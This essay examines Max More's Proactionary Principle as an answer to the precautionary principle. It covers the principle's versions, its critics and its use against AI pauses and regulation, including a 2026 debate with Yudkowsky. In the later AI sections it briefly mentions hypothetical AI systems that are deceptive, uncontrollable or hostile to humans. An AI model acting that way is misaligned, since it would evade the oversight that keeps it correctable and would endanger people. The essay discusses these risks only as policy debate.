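# Max More's Proactionary Principle and its use against precaution in AI policy

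## What does the Proactionary Principle say, and what was it meant to replace?

The Proactionary Principle is a rule for making decisions about new technologies. The philosopher Max More wrote it in 2004 and 2005 to replace the precautionary principle. Under the precautionary principle, people may or should take protective measures against a possible harm before science has established it. More presumes the opposite, that people should be free to innovate and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must justify the restriction with a full account of the risks, benefits and lost opportunities. He was thinking mainly of medicine and biotechnology, and the question of what his rule implies for AI came later.

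More chaired the Extropy Institute, a non-profit organisation in Austin, Texas, that promoted transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, through much longer lives, stronger senses and minds, and perhaps the transfer of minds to computers. Their particular opponent early in 2004 was President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which had published *Beyond Therapy*, a report that questioned using biotechnology to improve healthy bodies and minds. In a press release of 14 February, Extropy Institute (2004) called the report "ultraconservative" and announced the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference from 15 to 29 February. The organisers promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both *Beyond Therapy* and the use of the precautionary principle to turn the public against biotechnology. Natasha Vita-More, the institute's president, argued on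 grounds of personal liberty that nobody had the right to tell her she must be crippled or senile in old age.

The ten keynote contributors included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. More drew on their statements and the participants' discussions to write a first version, 1.0, which he set out for public comment in *The Proactionary Principle*. By mid-May, the longevity website Fight Aging! had reprinted the core of it in a piece also titled *The Proactionary Principle* and recommended it to readers, partly for its "snappy name".

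### The precautionary principle

More traces the precautionary principle to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and he is right that no single wording is generally accepted. Two texts come up most often. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. At a conference centre in Wisconsin, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators drew up the other text, the Wingspread Statement. They held that an activity which threatens any harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that its proponent should bear the burden of proof.

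Whoever bears the burden of proof must make the case, and loses if the evidence is unclear. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the environmental health network that convened the meeting, the participants thought existing risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard task of proving what had injured them.

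Rio is the standard example of a weak version and Wingspread of a strong one. More says that weak versions apply only to serious or irreversible harm, while strong ones apply to any harm. He adds that some versions, including Rio, require measures to be cost-effective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that weak and strong versions also differ in what they demand. The governments at Rio only ruled out an excuse for doing nothing, whereas the Wingspread group wanted action.

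Four years before More's summit, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) told decision-makers to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and to state the uncertainty at each stage. Any measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. It must also rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, stay open to review as evidence arrives, and allow officials to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. The Commission rejected the pursuit of zero risk and warned that a total ban may be disproportionate, though sometimes it is the only possible response. Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already carried the burden of proof, since they need approval before they can sell. Elsewhere, the Commission would consider shifting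 the burden case by case but refused to make that a general rule.

More's critique does not mention this document, which is awkward for him because it already includes several things he would ask for, above all proportionality, a count of the costs of both acting and not acting, and later review. But unlike More, the Commission gave public health more weight than economic considerations and wanted officials to count harms that may surface only after ten or twenty years, or in later generations.

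### How More describes his rival

More distinguishes the versions of precaution fairly carefully and quotes Rio's cost-effectiveness clause. He then concludes that all versions are "inadequate for their purpose" and skewed against progress, and objects to "the" principle as if its adherents never counted costs, even though the Rio clause he quotes takes costs into account. In his 2013 chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which he edited with Vita-More, he makes the even broader claim that precaution enshrines caution "as the prime and only value".

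His other quotations tend to be of extreme versions of the precautionary principle. One "alternative formulation" would forbid every new technology until science can prove that it will not harm health or the environment. More gives no source for it, and neither Rio nor Wingspread contains it. Strict versions did exist, though. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* quotes the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" while their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

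In the 2013 chapter, More uses a version of the precautionary principle from the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris, calling it a "well-known version" that they presented in *Nature* in 1999. Holm and Harris were critics of precaution, and spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) quotes the same passage and describes it as part of their critique. By More's own test this version is weak, since it covers only serious or irreversible harm. But it is stronger than Rio or Wingspread in another respect, because it requires measures that prevent the possibility of harm even where "the causal link is weak and the harm is unlikely to occur".

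He also makes mistakes about Wingspread. He dates it to 1999 in the early versions and to 1988 in the chapter, but the conference took place on 23–25 January 1998, according to IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). His early quotation drops the word "fully" from "not fully established", which makes the threshold for action sound lower. The Cato Institute's article has the same error, so he may have copied from a secondary source. His more serious omission is the end of the statement, where the participants call for an open and democratic process that includes affected parties and examines all alternatives, "including no action". In 2013 More faults precaution for lacking these same features. Environmentalists would probably read "no action" as leaving the project unbuilt and More as leaving it unregulated, but the Wingspread group did ask for the alternatives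 to be compared.

### The six objections

The first objection on More's list is that precautionists picture a new technology at its most disastrous and assume that doing without it will bring no disaster. This objection applies to the maximin rule, a precise version of precaution that selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore confine maximin to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, the threat is realistic, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum. More's objection counts against maximin as a general rule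 but not against this restricted form.

More next objects that precaution is a distraction, because money and effort that go to hypothetical dangers can't go to infection, hunger and other dangers that are certainly real. This argument from opportunity cost, the benefit people give up by choosing one course over another, is a sound reason to compare risks before acting on any of them. But proven dangers were once hypothetical too. In the usual example, asbestos, regulators waited for proof of the link with lung disease, and much of the damage was done by the time they had it.

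The third objection is that restrictions themselves do harm. Health rises with living standards, so a rule that slows the economy can shorten lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a sharper argument: since both regulating and not regulating carry some risk, a strong precautionary principle forbids both. Max More argued in 2013 that precaution is itself dangerous and so ought to prohibit itself. The economist Alan Randall replies that the paradox arises only if any risk triggers the rule and the risks on the two sides are about equal. Most formulations require a serious threat, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal. The objection still supports requiring that precautions not raise the overall level of danger, which defenders can accept.

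More's fourth complaint is that precautionists ignore the benefits of technology and favour nature over humanity. He cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who found that almost all human exposure to dangerous chemicals comes from natural ones, while the public fears synthetic ones. But precaution can take benefits into account. Some of its defenders use the minimax regret rule, which measures how far each option falls short of the best available one in each possible state of the world, then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Forgone benefits count as shortfalls. Other defenders accept that precaution gives more weight to harms than to benefits. They argue that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to do them good, a moral claim on which More's evidence about chemicals has no bearing.

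In his fifth point, More argues that precautionists have wrongly shifted the burden of proof, so that innovators must prove their innocence while activists need only raise a suspicion. The usual proposal is that innovators show safety to a set threshold, not that they prove absolute safety, which nobody could do. One practical argument for this requirement is that it gives companies a reason to investigate harm, whereas a company that may sell a product until someone proves it harmful has a reason not to look. Some writers would have both sides share the burden, with critics bringing some evidence of danger and producers supplying information about the product. More instead puts the burden on those who want to restrict.

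The common law comes last. It holds people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to the foreseeable risk. More likens precaution to a preliminary injunction without a court. Stephen Gordon, a reader commenting on the Fight Aging! post in May 2004, supplied the formula behind the comparison, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If B is less than P × L, omitting the precaution is negligent. A safeguard that costs $1 million is worth having against a 1% chance of losing $500 million, because the expected loss, P × L, is $5 million. Hand's formula supports More less than he might wish, because it can require a burdensome precaution against a harm that will probably never happen, which is close to what weak precaution permits.

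The 2013 chapter adds other charges, including that precaution is vague and invites corruption. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, arguing that precaution is in principle no vaguer than other decision rules and that practice can make it precise.

### The ten components

On 8 November 2005, More sent the institute's mailing list what he called an almost final text of the principle (More 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*). It was to be the centre of a book he had half written. He compared the principle to a set of Russian dolls, with a short statement on the outside and ten components within.

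1. Guard the Freedom to Innovate. Those who propose a restriction carry the burden of proof, and decision-makers should examine every proposed measure closely.
2. Use Objective Methods. Decision-makers should follow an explicit procedure, forecast from the available science and disclose how they did it. To reduce bias they should choose disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and have panels review the work.
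3. Be Comprehensive. They should consider every reasonable course, including doing nothing, and estimate the opportunities lost if society abandons the technology. The estimate should cover the risks of substitutes and effects that are indirect or widely spread.
4. Be Open. They should weigh the interests of everyone whom the decision may affect, and let those people contribute.
5. Simplify. The method should be no more complex than the problem needs.
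6. Prioritize and Triage. In choosing among remedies for side effects, they should put humans and other intelligent life before other species, human health before purely environmental harm (within reason), immediate threats before distant ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should prefer the measure with the highest expected value, favouring action on more certain threats and on irreversible or lasting effects.
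7. Apply Measures Proportionally. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the activity also has benefits, they should discount the harm by how far people could adapt to it. A restriction should be no larger than the probable effects warrant.
8. Respect Tradeoffs. People weigh shared values differently, and where feasible they should make their own trade-offs.
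9. Treat Symmetrically. A technological risk should count the same as a natural risk, and the benefits of technology should count in full.
10. Renew and Refresh. Each decision should carry a trigger that makes officials return to it once conditions may have changed.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and a regulator who followed the European Commission's guidance would recognise most of it. The list favours new technology because of where it places the burden of proof. If the evidence is balanced after careful forecasting, the technology goes ahead. Read literally, that rule would also count against licensing laws that require a drug company to show a drug is safe before selling it.

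The list also favors technology in how it treats adaptation. Under More's principle, decision-makers should give less weight to a useful technology's harms the more easily people can cope with them, but he doesn't ask them to give less weight to lost opportunities the more easily people can cope without the technology.

In the sixth component, More tells decision-makers to find the highest expected value by favouring more certain threats, but these instructions can conflict. Suppose one measure would prevent a harm of 100 units that is 90% likely, and another, at the same cost, would prevent a harm of 2,000 units that is 10% likely. The second measure has the higher expected value (200 against 90), but favouring the more certain threat means choosing the first. The two instructions reliably agree only when the harms are of similar size, so the conflict is greatest for large, unlikely harms.

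### From seven factors to five

More revised the text several times. Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* (July 2005) left the six objections unchanged. He posted a reworded list on his blog as *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, and thoroughly rewrote the text for the 2013 chapter.

| Version | Date | Structure | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2004 | Seven factors | First public draft |
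| 1.2 | 29 July 2005 | Announces nine components, lists ten | Adds rules for forecasting, an open process, simplicity and a trigger for review |
| Mailing list | 8 November 2005 | Ten components | Merges two overlapping rules on priorities; adds respect for trade-offs |
| Blog | March 2008 | Ten components, reworded | Drops the priority of humans over other species; asks for restrictions as narrow as will still work |
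| Book chapter | 2013 | Five "Pro-Actions" | Moves the burden of proof to the preamble; adds restitution for harm |

The most important change was an early revision to the opening statement. In version 1.0, the duties to assess risks and count costs arise "when restrictive measures are proposed", so they fall on regulators and campaigners. From version 1.2 on, they fall on anyone deciding whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, including developers. More also softened the closing demand, from protecting the freedom to innovate to giving it "a high priority". These changes turned a set of conditions for restrictions into something closer to a general decision procedure, although More left the burden of proof unchanged.

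Under the five Pro-Actions of 2013, decision-makers should be objective and comprehensive, rank natural and human risks together, consider diverse views, keep responses and restitution proportionate, and revisit their decisions. The list no longer includes simplicity or the priority of human health over the environment. The burden of proof, previously one of ten components, is now in the preamble, ahead of all the others. Restitution gives the innovator a duty in return. Whoever is responsible for a harm, usually the producer but sometimes the user, should pay for it quickly. This fits More's old preference for the common law, in which people act first and answer for the damage afterwards. He also now prefers warnings and limited experiments to general bans.

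In a new sentence, More writes that greater uncertainty weakens the justification for major policy changes. Governments had agreed at Rio that uncertainty should not delay measures against serious harm, but More now treats it as a reason to hold back, at least from large measures.

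## How did the principle develop between 2006 and 2014?

On 13 May 2006, More spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which accelerating technology leads to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. The organisers announced a question for each main speaker in a press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropy Institute's mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. More's question was whether our "emotional, social, psychological, ethical intelligence and self-awareness" would keep up with our expanding cognitive abilities.

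His talk was titled "Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?", according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive kept by the institute that co-founded the event. The archive has audio of the talk but no transcript, and the blog posts quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* discuss other speakers, so it is unclear how More answered the question or whether he mentioned the Proactionary Principle. The subject had long interested him. Four years earlier, in More and Kurzweil's *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he traced his transhumanism to realising how limited human beings are in their wisdom and emotional development.

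The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at the same event about AI and existential risks. In the published transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he describes a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its intensity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. An existential risk is extreme in scope and intensity because it threatens human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Bostrom had argued in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, that trial and error cannot work against such dangers, since humanity may not get a second try. This argument is a difficulty for More, who objects that precaution stops people learning by experiment and wants officials to correct their decisions as results come in.

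### Nanotechnology as an early test

More had already applied his principle to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, which some people feared could be catastrophic. He lectured on it in Lincoln, Vermont, on 20 July 2005, and *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* published the lecture the next year alongside papers by Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues (2006). More (2006) acknowledged possible harms ranging from minor ones to "huge world-eating problems", a reference to machines that copy themselves out of control. He set these against the prospect of material abundance, longer lives and a restored environment.

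Much of the lecture is about why people judge such risks badly. More listed 18 biases, including overconfidence and groupthink, and said that human brains cope poorly with extremely unlikely events. He recommended the explicit decision procedure that was already part of his principle. This is sensible advice, but it favours neither side, because people who have never seen a particular kind of disaster may underestimate the risk as easily as they exaggerate it.

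He was more one-sided about regulators. He argued that if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that injures children, the officials responsible may lose their jobs, whereas hardly anyone hears about a useful drug that the agency blocks. Regulators therefore lean towards restriction. This incentive is real, but More chose a bad example. He said the FDA had wrongly approved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but the agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval at the time. Her caution kept the drug off the American market while it injured thousands of babies elsewhere, so the case is better evidence for making producers show safety first.

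In the lecture, More argued mainly against Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would endanger the human species, and he proposed "relinquishment", under which people would give up the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He accepted that this would require inspections like those for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale. More called the idea terrifying. He also doubted that regulation could stop the military and terrorist uses that worried people most, saying "No one is going to submit their nano-terrorist device to the FDA". As alternatives to restriction, he suggested industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards and pressure from ethical investors.

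The remark about terrorists is a fair objection to a system that relies on inventors to apply for approval. It has less force against Joy, who wanted inspectors to look for violations, and it does not address accidents in law-abiding laboratories. More's alternatives have the same weakness, since a terrorist would ignore an industry standard as readily as a law. More said that people should ask "which way should we go" as well as whether to go at all, and that some ways of testing a technology are better than others. But he did not estimate how likely the world-eating problem was or what people would lose through relinquishment, so he never made the comparison that his principle requires.

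Mike Treder, who directed the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, spoke at the same workshop and took a different view of timing. He discussed the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that could build a copy of itself within a day. If every copy did the same, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 days. Treder feared an arms race too fast to stabilise. He wanted international agreements in place before nanofactories existed, because negotiating the agreements might take longer than inventing the technology. He thought that all countries would ideally develop it together in a single programme.

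Treder wanted nanotechnology as soon as it could be had safely, and he helped More's case by pointing out that a smuggler could carry a nanofactory the size of a penny across a border. He and More disagreed about whether the rules can wait. More's preference for learning by doing depends on harm building up slowly enough for people to notice it and respond, and a technology that doubles every day might not allow that.

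### Extinction in the 2013 chapter

More's chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* addresses extinction directly in one paragraph. He finds it curious that some people expect rapid and mostly beneficial progress but think it could kill everyone. His examples are a superintelligent AI that eliminates humans, runaway nanomachines, and engineered viruses that are highly infectious and highly lethal. He adds natural dangers such as asteroid strikes and gamma-ray bursts. He writes that people should discuss all of these, but not so obsessively that they join the supporters of precaution, because "Stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky."

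That is true, and anyone who proposes to stop a technology should count the risks of stopping it. But the natural dangers on More's list add little to those risks. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The natural risk is probably far lower than 1% per century, and a delay of a few decades would not expose humanity to much of it.

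More makes a better argument just before this passage, when he asks what has happened to the cures for major diseases. Even if progress is inevitable in the long run, he says, a delay of years or decades can determine whether people alive today survive. The loss from such a delay is serious, but it differs in kind from extinction, which would kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing. More does not say how to compare the two.

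His positive proposal is that defences should advance faster than threats. If some groups will try to make "superbugs", others should develop faster and more powerful ways to detect and defeat them. This argument works well for engineered viruses, because researchers can improve vaccines and detection systems without making anything more dangerous. It works less well for superintelligent AI, because the threat may come from the developers' own most advanced system, and a defence may need another system of similar ability, which its makers would also have to control. The argument is somewhat stronger if hostile or careless groups will build such systems anyway.

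Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a similar idea called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. More adopts the recommendation to speed up protective technologies but leaves out the one to slow down dangerous ones.

Elsewhere in the chapter, More proposes testing the precautionary principle by asking whether it would have allowed the great advances of the past. He thinks the principle, applied literally, would have blocked nearly all of them, including aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. The test works against a rule that forbids anything with a conceivable danger. It is little help in judging the risk of extinction, though, because nobody could look back on a technology that had killed everyone.

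He also complains that versions of precaution which refer to "irreversible harm" do not explain irreversibility. He writes that a claim of irreversibility may be false and that some irreversible changes are minor. Yet he himself gives priority to irreversible effects without explaining the term. Extinction by AI would have priority because it is irreversible, but it is also hypothetical, and he prefers to deal with proven threats first. He gives no rule for choosing between these two priorities.

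The rest of More's principle was designed for harms smaller than extinction. He wanted organisations to make restitution for damage and to keep monitoring a product after its release, so that daily use becomes a continuing "large-scale" experiment. This could work for a drug with unexpected side effects, but after an extinction nobody would be left to make or receive restitution, or to revise the decision.

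More's preference for warnings over bans makes sense for someone deciding whether to take an experimental medicine. But a person who declines to use a dangerous virus or AI system is still exposed to what other people do with it.

### *The Proactionary Imperative*

In 2014 the sociologist Steve Fuller and the legal scholar Veronika Lipińska turned the principle into a political programme in *The Proactionary Imperative*. More had offered his rule to anyone facing a complex decision about technology and said that it was "not a transhumanist-specific decision method", but Fuller and Lipińska subtitled their book *A Foundation for Transhumanism*. They begin by claiming that people differ from other animals in taking calculated risks, and that they have prospered by profiting from their successes and learning from their failures. The book also has a theological side, defending "playing God" as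 a proper human ambition.

The claim about risk is plausible as history up to a point, but most of the gambles behind human success were local. A ship could sink or a settlement could starve while other people carried on and learned from it. Humanity's success with many separate risks is weak evidence that it should take a single risk whose outcome everyone shares.

Fuller and Lipińska expect the division between left and right to give way to one between precautionary and proactionary camps. Environmentalists and traditional conservatives would join the precautionary camp, while free-market libertarians and technocratic socialists would join the proactionary one. Hughes had made a similar argument at the Vermont workshop, saying that "biopolitics" was adding a third dimension to disputes over economics and culture. He pointed to a Chicago institute with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing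 fellows, where anti-abortion activists and supporters of abortion rights shared a suspicion of biotechnology.

Hughes's version seems more accurate, because adding a new dimension does not remove the old disagreements. Libertarians and socialists who both welcome a technology can still argue over who should pay for it, own it and answer for its failures. Fuller and Lipińska disagree with More on those questions.

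More relies on individual choice and legal liability. Fuller and Lipińska give the state a large role. It would encourage people to take risks, including by taking part in experiments, and would compensate anyone harmed. The welfare state would become a kind of insurance for risk-taking. Hughes, who called himself a democratic transhumanist, also wanted public policy to make enhancement available to everyone. He associated More's Extropy Institute with a libertarian strand of the movement.

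Company liability and state compensation each partly make up for the other's weakness. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million, because bankruptcy caps what it pays. A state could compensate the victims more fully, but if it doesn't charge the company for the risk, the company keeps the profits and has less reason to prevent the harm. Neither arrangement helps if the damage is so great that no functioning state remains.

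The two authors also treat genes as capital, an inheritance that people are entitled, and perhaps obliged, to put to productive use. From there they try to rehabilitate eugenics, the project of improving the inherited qualities of a population, which they think should not be remembered only for Nazi crimes. Eugenics had many supporters outside Nazi Germany, including socialists and liberal reformers, but coercion was common outside Germany too. Under state eugenics laws, American officials had more than 60,000 people sterilised, many by force.

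This is the book's sharpest break with More. He defends the freedom to enhance oneself and asks decision-makers to respect people's different values. That freedom includes the freedom to decline. If genes count as capital that their owner ought to develop, refusing enhancement starts to look like waste, and a state that invests in its population's biology gains an interest in who refuses. Compensating people harmed by an experiment does not remove this problem, because later payment is no substitute for their consent.

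Fuller has also complained that Bostrom's idea of existential risk is precautionary. The complaint has some merit, because Bostrom wants people to act against some dangers before anyone has shown they are real, and the stakes he describes are so large that even a small probability can justify costly measures. A politician could use the idea to block almost anything by telling a frightening enough story.

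But Bostrom fits badly into the precautionary camp. He is a transhumanist who helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His definition of existential risk covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, including a future in which people survive but never develop much further. By that standard, permanently giving up advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom can therefore agree with More that stopping progress is risky and still favour temporarily slowing a particular technology. He can also accept that people learn from failure, which is central to Fuller and Lipińska's case, while denying that this justifies risking a failure nobody could learn from.

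## Who has used it against AI pauses and regulation?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, but the laboratories ignored it.

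A movement with the opposite aim, effective accelerationism (e/acc), already existed. Its supporters want people to develop AI, and technology in general, as fast as possible. The encyclopedia article *Effective accelerationism* traces the name to a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the dispute in terms close to More's: people worried about AI safety follow the precautionary principle, while accelerationists think that "we will only learn by doing".

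More's position is more moderate than e/acc's, and few of the people who argue against slowing AI have cited him.

### More on AI since 2023

By June 2023 More had published the essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", which asked people to weigh the potential benefits of advanced AI as well as its dangers. The futurist David Wood replied on his blog in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He objected that More left humanity only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. Wood compared the situation to that of travellers who reach a dangerous river and can also look for a safer place to cross.

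More denied this in a comment three days later. He said he had listed measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, and that he wanted to hold the makers and users of AI liable for harm, whereas someone who cared only about speed would have exempted them. He added that the Proactionary Principle helps people find "the most reasonable level of cautionary measures". He also said he could accept Wood's closing suggestions, which were mostly for research into how AI might fail and when past regulation had worked.

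They disagreed more about who should act on that research. Wood wanted regulators to let people learn from local failures but to act differently where a failure could ruin everyone. More replied that regulators respond to their own incentives and that the industries they oversee tend to capture them. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example and opposed a central Department of AI. This is a reasonable worry about any new agency, but it doesn't answer Wood's point that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. More said he would need a longer discussion to deal with the rest.

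Wood also objected to More's arithmetic. More had borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan a list of eight conditions that must supposedly all hold before AI could cause a catastrophe, including that the AI has real intelligence and is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Multiplying their probabilities gives about 0.4% if each is 50%, but 43% if each is 90%. Each probability should also assume that the earlier conditions hold, because an intelligent, deceptive and self-improving AI is more likely than an ordinary one to be uncontrollable.

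Wood thought people should add probabilities rather than multiply them, since AI could go wrong in many separate ways. Five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, give a total chance of nearly 10%. The sensible method is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions along each route, then combine the results across routes. More admitted he had been uneasy about multiplying and said he had ended up listing obstacles to disaster in the essay instead. He still thought his approach mostly suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone, but agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

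In November 2024, More pointed his newsletter's readers to an essay on effective accelerationism. His 2023 proposals had already set him apart from that movement because they included measures he expected to slow AI down, which its supporters would hardly welcome.

In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (June 2025) and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (August 2025), More wrote that he expected AI to bring a surge of progress rather than a sudden break with the past. His reasons were that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, many people distrust it, and rules differ between countries. He also doubted that human-level AI would automatically lead to superintelligence, because this would require a better understanding of intelligence as well as faster machines.

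Most of these brakes slow the use of AI in the wider economy and would do less to slow a laboratory that used its own AI systems to design better ones. They also weaken More's argument from lost opportunities, because if companies need years to absorb the AI they already have, they lose less from a short delay to the next model.

In the second post, More asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly produce ever more capable successors. The question is unusual for an opponent of precaution because it implies that some progress might be worth avoiding. He also appears to have replied to a sceptical reader, agreeing that economic growth had not been speeding up and that AI had so far shown no sign of changing this.

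### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More debated AI online with Natasha Vita-More, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), More accepted that the risk was above zero but wanted it weighed against the harm of not building AI. He argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing, which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, might prevent. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a declared supporter of AI development, reports that More described deaths from ageing, rather loosely, as the extinction of every living person.

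More's second objection was that nobody could reliably prevent AI development without a global authoritarian regime, which would itself threaten human freedom. Yudkowsky lent this worry some support when Vita-More asked him about countries that break an agreement. He imagined the United States and China banning AI together and then bombing North Korea's data centres if it broke the agreement. Sandberg thought that treaties shape behaviour more than people assume, but that AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons because it needs less and less equipment.

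More also asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against humans, and why some wouldn't settle for a good enough outcome or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that AIs don't need to want the same thing, and that an AI with a thousand goals, "none of which is friendly to you", is as dangerous as an AI with one. This explains how very different systems could produce the same disaster, but it assumes that none of them would care about people, which was part of what More doubted.

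More also argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were running short of good training data and had produced nothing truly novel. The second claim was out of date by the end of the year, when AI models had solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

### Writers who cite the principle

The clearest use of More's principle in AI policy came ten months before the pause letter. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst now at the R Street Institute think tank, argued that the proactionary principle is "the better general policy default for AI". He named More and quoted the 2008 version, in which More asks people to protect the freedom to innovate while planning for "collateral effects".

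Thierer treats "permissionless innovation", the phrase he is best known for, as another name for the same idea. It means that people may, by default, try new technologies and business models without asking first. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts this with precaution, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

Permissionless innovation and the Proactionary Principle overlap less than Thierer suggests. Permissionless innovation corresponds to More's opening presumption, but More also asks for a full assessment of the alternatives. A government could adopt permissionless innovation without making that assessment.

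Like More, Thierer puts the burden of proof on critics, who must show that an AI system is dangerous through a cost-benefit analysis that includes the benefits a restriction would forgo. He prefers to deal with most failures after they happen, through remedies such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. He thinks programmers will discover many faults only by using and revising their systems.

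But Thierer would allow the strictest controls where the possible harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test, and that some police uses of profiling algorithms may too. His wording is looser than More's because he joins his conditions with "or", while More considers a restriction only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe. Read literally, Thierer's test could allow strict controls on an AI system that had only a small chance of causing a catastrophe. He probably didn't intend this, since he also warns against building policy on hypothetical worst cases.

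Much of Thierer's argument does not depend on More. He quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in 1989 that people who must know the outcome before they act can never act, and Virginia Postrel's 1998 defence of progress through correctable mistakes. Both works predate More's principle. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, Thierer announced a 40-page study of AI governance. On Technology Liberation Front, he summarised its central question as whether people could deal with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, without starting from the precautionary principle.

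Other writers have used More's term in ways that bear less directly on policy. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2008 essay, "The Pro-Actionary Principle," that people must evaluate technologies by using them. Steve Fuller used the term when he complained about Bostrom in a 2015 article for IEET, a transhumanist institute.

### Other opponents of precaution

Opponents of AI regulation much more often attack the precautionary principle and offer an alternative under another name. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published "Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence". They favoured an "innovation principle", under which governments should encourage innovation because most of it is beneficial and poses little risk. Thierer later equated this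 with More's principle.

ITIF's version relies on a claim about the average innovation, while More's procedure requires officials to examine the specific technology under consideration. This difference matters if a few technologies are far more dangerous than the rest. Some researchers have nonetheless adopted the newer phrase. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which reports a survey of 1,330 American adults, describes the choice over AI regulation as one between the precautionary principle and an "innovation principle", and cites Thierer.

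The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is probably the most prominent opponent of precaution in AI. Gordon (2023) reports in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* that his first essay on the subject appeared on 6 June 2023. In the essay, published on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen called developing AI a moral obligation. He complained that some people want society to take a "precautionary stance" because he cannot rule out a future catastrophe, and that they would enforce it with violence. Like More, he put the burden of proof on them by demanding a testable hypothesis.

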